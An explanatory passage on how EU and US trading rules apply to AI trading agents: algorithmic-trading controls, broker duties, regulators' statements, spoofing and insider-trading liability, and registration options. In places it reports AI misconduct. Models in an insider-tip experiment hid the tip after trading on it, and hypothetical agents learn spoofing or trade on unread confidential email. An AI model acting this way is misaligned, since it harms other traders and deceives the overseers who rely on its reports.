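The EU's rules cover the trading program as well as its orders. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The law defines this as trading in which a computer decides matters such as whether, when and at what price to send an order, with little or no human involvement. A language model that places its own orders fits the definition.

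Under Article 17, these firms must set trading limits, prevent mistaken orders, and test and monitor their systems. They must also tell their regulator that they use algorithmic trading. A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, explains how to do this.

Before using a trading algorithm or making a major change to it, a firm must test it away from the live market and get approval from a person chosen by senior management. The firm then introduces the algorithm under preset limits, for example on the number of securities it trades. Every order must pass checks on its price, value and volume, and the firm must also limit the number of messages it sends to the exchange. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

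RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. It has to assess its systems every year, and firms that trade at high frequency must keep records of their orders for five years.

These tests are harder to apply to a language model than to a fixed rule, because the same input can lead to different orders. An outside AI company may also update the model. A careful firm would treat each new version as a major change and repeat the tests.

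A retail customer who runs an agent at home is not normally an investment firm, so does not have to follow Article 17. The article also requires firms to control clients who use the firms' trading codes to send orders directly to an exchange. Ordinary online brokerage generally does not count as direct access, because the customer cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which an order reaches the exchange.

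MiFID II requires a company to be authorized if it manages clients' portfolios at its own discretion, and using an agent to make the decisions does not obviously exempt it.

| Rule | Customer's own agent | Agent that a broker supplies and runs |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Covers its share and share-option orders; the duty falls on the broker with exchange access | The same |
| Regulation Best Interest | Probably not, unless the broker recommends the trade or strategy | Probably, if the agent recommends trades or strategies |
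| FINRA supervision rules | Cover how the broker handles the account | Cover the broker's use of the agent as well |
| MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 | Generally not, through an ordinary online broker | Probably, if the agent decides on orders by itself |
| Laws on manipulation and insider trading | Yes | Yes |

### What US regulators have said about agents

In December 2025, FINRA published its 2026 oversight report, which has a new section on generative AI, *GenAI* (FINRA, 2025). The section warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed their authority or disclose sensitive data. It also warns that their reasoning may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to make decisions that hurt investors.

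The existing FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, whatever technology it uses. Without adding new rules, FINRA also suggests that firms consider where a person should review an agent's work, how to log its actions and how to restrict what it can do. It also suggests recording which version of a model the firm used and when.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed types of agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. The post states that it creates no new legal requirements. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that brokers and advisers who use agents without meaningful human review already run a significant risk of breaking existing rules.

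This guidance is mostly about agents that brokers use. On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic House members, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agents that customers connect. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on false information or prompt injection, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

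The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and advisers use with investors. The SEC had withdrawn the proposal in 2025. They requested answers by July 31, but the SEC had published no reply by August 13, according to the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*

The CFTC has said more about agents but has also left the main questions open. In May 2026 its chair, Michael Selig, said the agency might regulate how exchanges and other supervised firms use AI, according to Corso (2026), *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*. In an October 28 speech, Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency on a user's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*. His example was a refrigerator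 that earns rewards on its owner's cryptocurrency. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### When nobody meant to manipulate the market

Many rules against market abuse depend on what a person intended or knew. US commodities law, for example, bans spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader might place a large bid to raise the price, sell at the higher price, and then cancel the bid. Honest traders also often cancel orders because prices change, so intent distinguishes spoofing from ordinary trading.

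An agent might learn that posting and cancelling large offers is profitable, although nobody told it to mislead anyone. The case against its principal then depends on what the principal did:

- If the principal told the agent to move the price with fake offers, the principal had the intent and used the agent as a tool.
- If the principal saw repeated alerts about such orders and left the agent running, a regulator could argue that they knew about the conduct or were reckless.
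- If the principal gave a lawful instruction and had no warning, there may be no person with the required intent.

CFTC Rule 180.1 bans fraud and manipulative schemes, whether intentional or reckless, but proving recklessness still requires evidence about a person. According to LexBlog, the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms. It is unclear how far this applies to an agent that develops its own way of trading. In a December 2024 letter, CFTC staff confirmed that existing rules apply when supervised firms use AI, but they did not explain how to establish intent.

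Another provision of the Commodity Exchange Act might help regulators. It treats the act of an "agent, or other person" working for someone, within the scope of that work, as the employer's own act. This makes a firm answerable for an employee's spoofing even if its managers knew nothing about it, but in that case the employee had the intent. If software did the spoofing, a court would have to decide whether the program is legally an agent and whether it can intend anything.

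EU law relies less on intent. Its Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and lists algorithmic trading as one way of giving them. A regulator can therefore act on the effect of an agent's orders without first proving what its principal intended. A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it and compliance with accepted market practice.

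### Confidential information that only the agent has read

Insider trading raises the same problem, but with knowledge instead of intent. Suppose an employee lets an agent read their work email to manage their calendar, and the same agent trades shares for them. The agent reads a message the employee hasn't opened, which mentions that the company is about to buy a competitor, and buys the competitor's shares.

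Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, a person trades on inside information if they are aware of it when they make the trade. The employee was not aware of the message. If a human assistant had read it and placed the order, the assistant could be liable. Here, no person knew about both the inside information and the trade. A prosecutor could argue that the agent's information counts as the employee's, or that connecting a trading agent to confidential email was reckless, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

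Rule 10b5-1 also gives a firm a defense if it can show that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the inside information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. If an agent made the decision, it is unclear whose lack of knowledge the firm would have to show.

The employee can avoid the problem by using separate agents for email and trading, with no shared memory. A record of everything the trading agent read would then be evidence that it never received the message. The agent's own account would be much weaker evidence, since models in the insider-tip experiment usually hid the tip after trading on it.

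### Event contracts and inside information

Inside information is common in prediction markets because many contracts concern decisions that a few people make or learn about early. Commodities law allows some trading on private knowledge. A farmer may sell wheat futures after seeing their own poor harvest, and a firm may hedge based on its own business plans. Trading becomes illegal when someone obtains the information by deceit or uses it in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty of confidentiality.

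The law is stricter about government information. Members of Congress, their staff and other federal employees may not use nonpublic information from their work to trade for personal gain in markets the CFTC oversees. In the example of the bill, a Senate aide who knows of an unpublished vote count could not lawfully buy Yes contracts. The trade would still be unlawful if the aide gave the count to an agent and had it place the order.

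In April 2026 CFTC chair Selig told Congress that the agency would aggressively pursue fraud and insider trading in prediction markets, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). Selig also defended the agency's authority over these markets against the view that they are gambling, which states regulate. In May, after several suspiciously timed bets on military action, Selig said the CFTC was looking for people in the United States who used virtual private networks to reach Polymarket's offshore platform, and that it would find them, according to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026).

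The CFTC uses AI to flag suspicious trading patterns and decide when to demand records from a trader. A flagged pattern can lead investigators to an agent's orders, but the investigators still need to find out what the agent had read and who gave it access.

Other rules on event contracts apply to the exchange, which may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC can also ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. These rules can remove a dangerous contract from the market, but they do not limit how an agent trades the remaining contracts.

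### Who should have to pay or register?

Lawmakers could make principals strictly liable for harm their agents do to other traders, who could then claim compensation without proving intent or any other fault. Strict liability would also give principals a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing others $50,000 of losses, an average of $500 a year. A safeguard that costs $200 a year and halves that chance would save an average of $250 a year, so a principal who must pay for the harm would buy it.

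The incentive fails if the principal cannot pay. A customer who has only the $5,000 in the account would save an average of $25 a year by halving the risk, so they would not spend $200 to do it. Compulsory insurance could solve this, but insurers would need data on how often agents cause harm. Strict liability is also hard to justify for criminal penalties, since it could punish someone who took every reasonable precaution.

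Putting more duties on brokers would make it easier to collect compensation and enforce limits, because brokers are far fewer than customers, have more money, and handle every order. Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, along with approval steps, logs and a dispute process. A mandatory order-size limit for new agents, for example $1,000, would have stopped the mistaken $4,000 purchase.

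A broker cannot see why an agent placed an order, so it should not have to guarantee that every trade is sensible. Such a guarantee would make the broker liable for its customers' losses, and it might respond by refusing agents or charging high fees. Customers could then move to cryptocurrency wallets, where no broker checks their orders.

A third approach is to make the people behind agents register as brokers or investment advisers, which would put them under supervision and give them duties to their customers. The law already requires this of some businesses, but it is unclear who would have to register when several companies contribute to one agent. LexBlog lists the developer, the platform and the firm that licenses the software as possible advisers.

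Recent CFTC decisions offer one way to decide when a software provider must register as a broker. In March 2026, CFTC staff agreed not to take action against Phantom, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, for offering access to derivatives without registering. According to Lofchie's *CFTC Grants IB Registration Relief for Crypto Wallet Software Provider*, Phantom had said that its software would be passive, giving no "buy" or "sell" signals and exercising no discretion over how orders are sent and filled. CFTC staff later extended similar relief to other providers of passive software, according to Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*.

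A market agent chooses what to buy and when, which Phantom promised not to do, so the agent's provider would have difficulty relying on this relief. A reasonable rule would require registration from any company paid to run an agent with discretion over customers' money, but not from one that supplies only a general-purpose model.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering some firms that used algorithms to trade directly on futures exchanges. The plan would also have given the agency access to their source code, which the industry strongly opposed. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption from electronic trading.

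None of these approaches covers every agent. A hobbyist who runs a homemade agent from a cryptocurrency wallet has no broker and sells no service, so of the three, only strict liability would apply. Anyone the agent harmed would still have to find out who owned the wallet.
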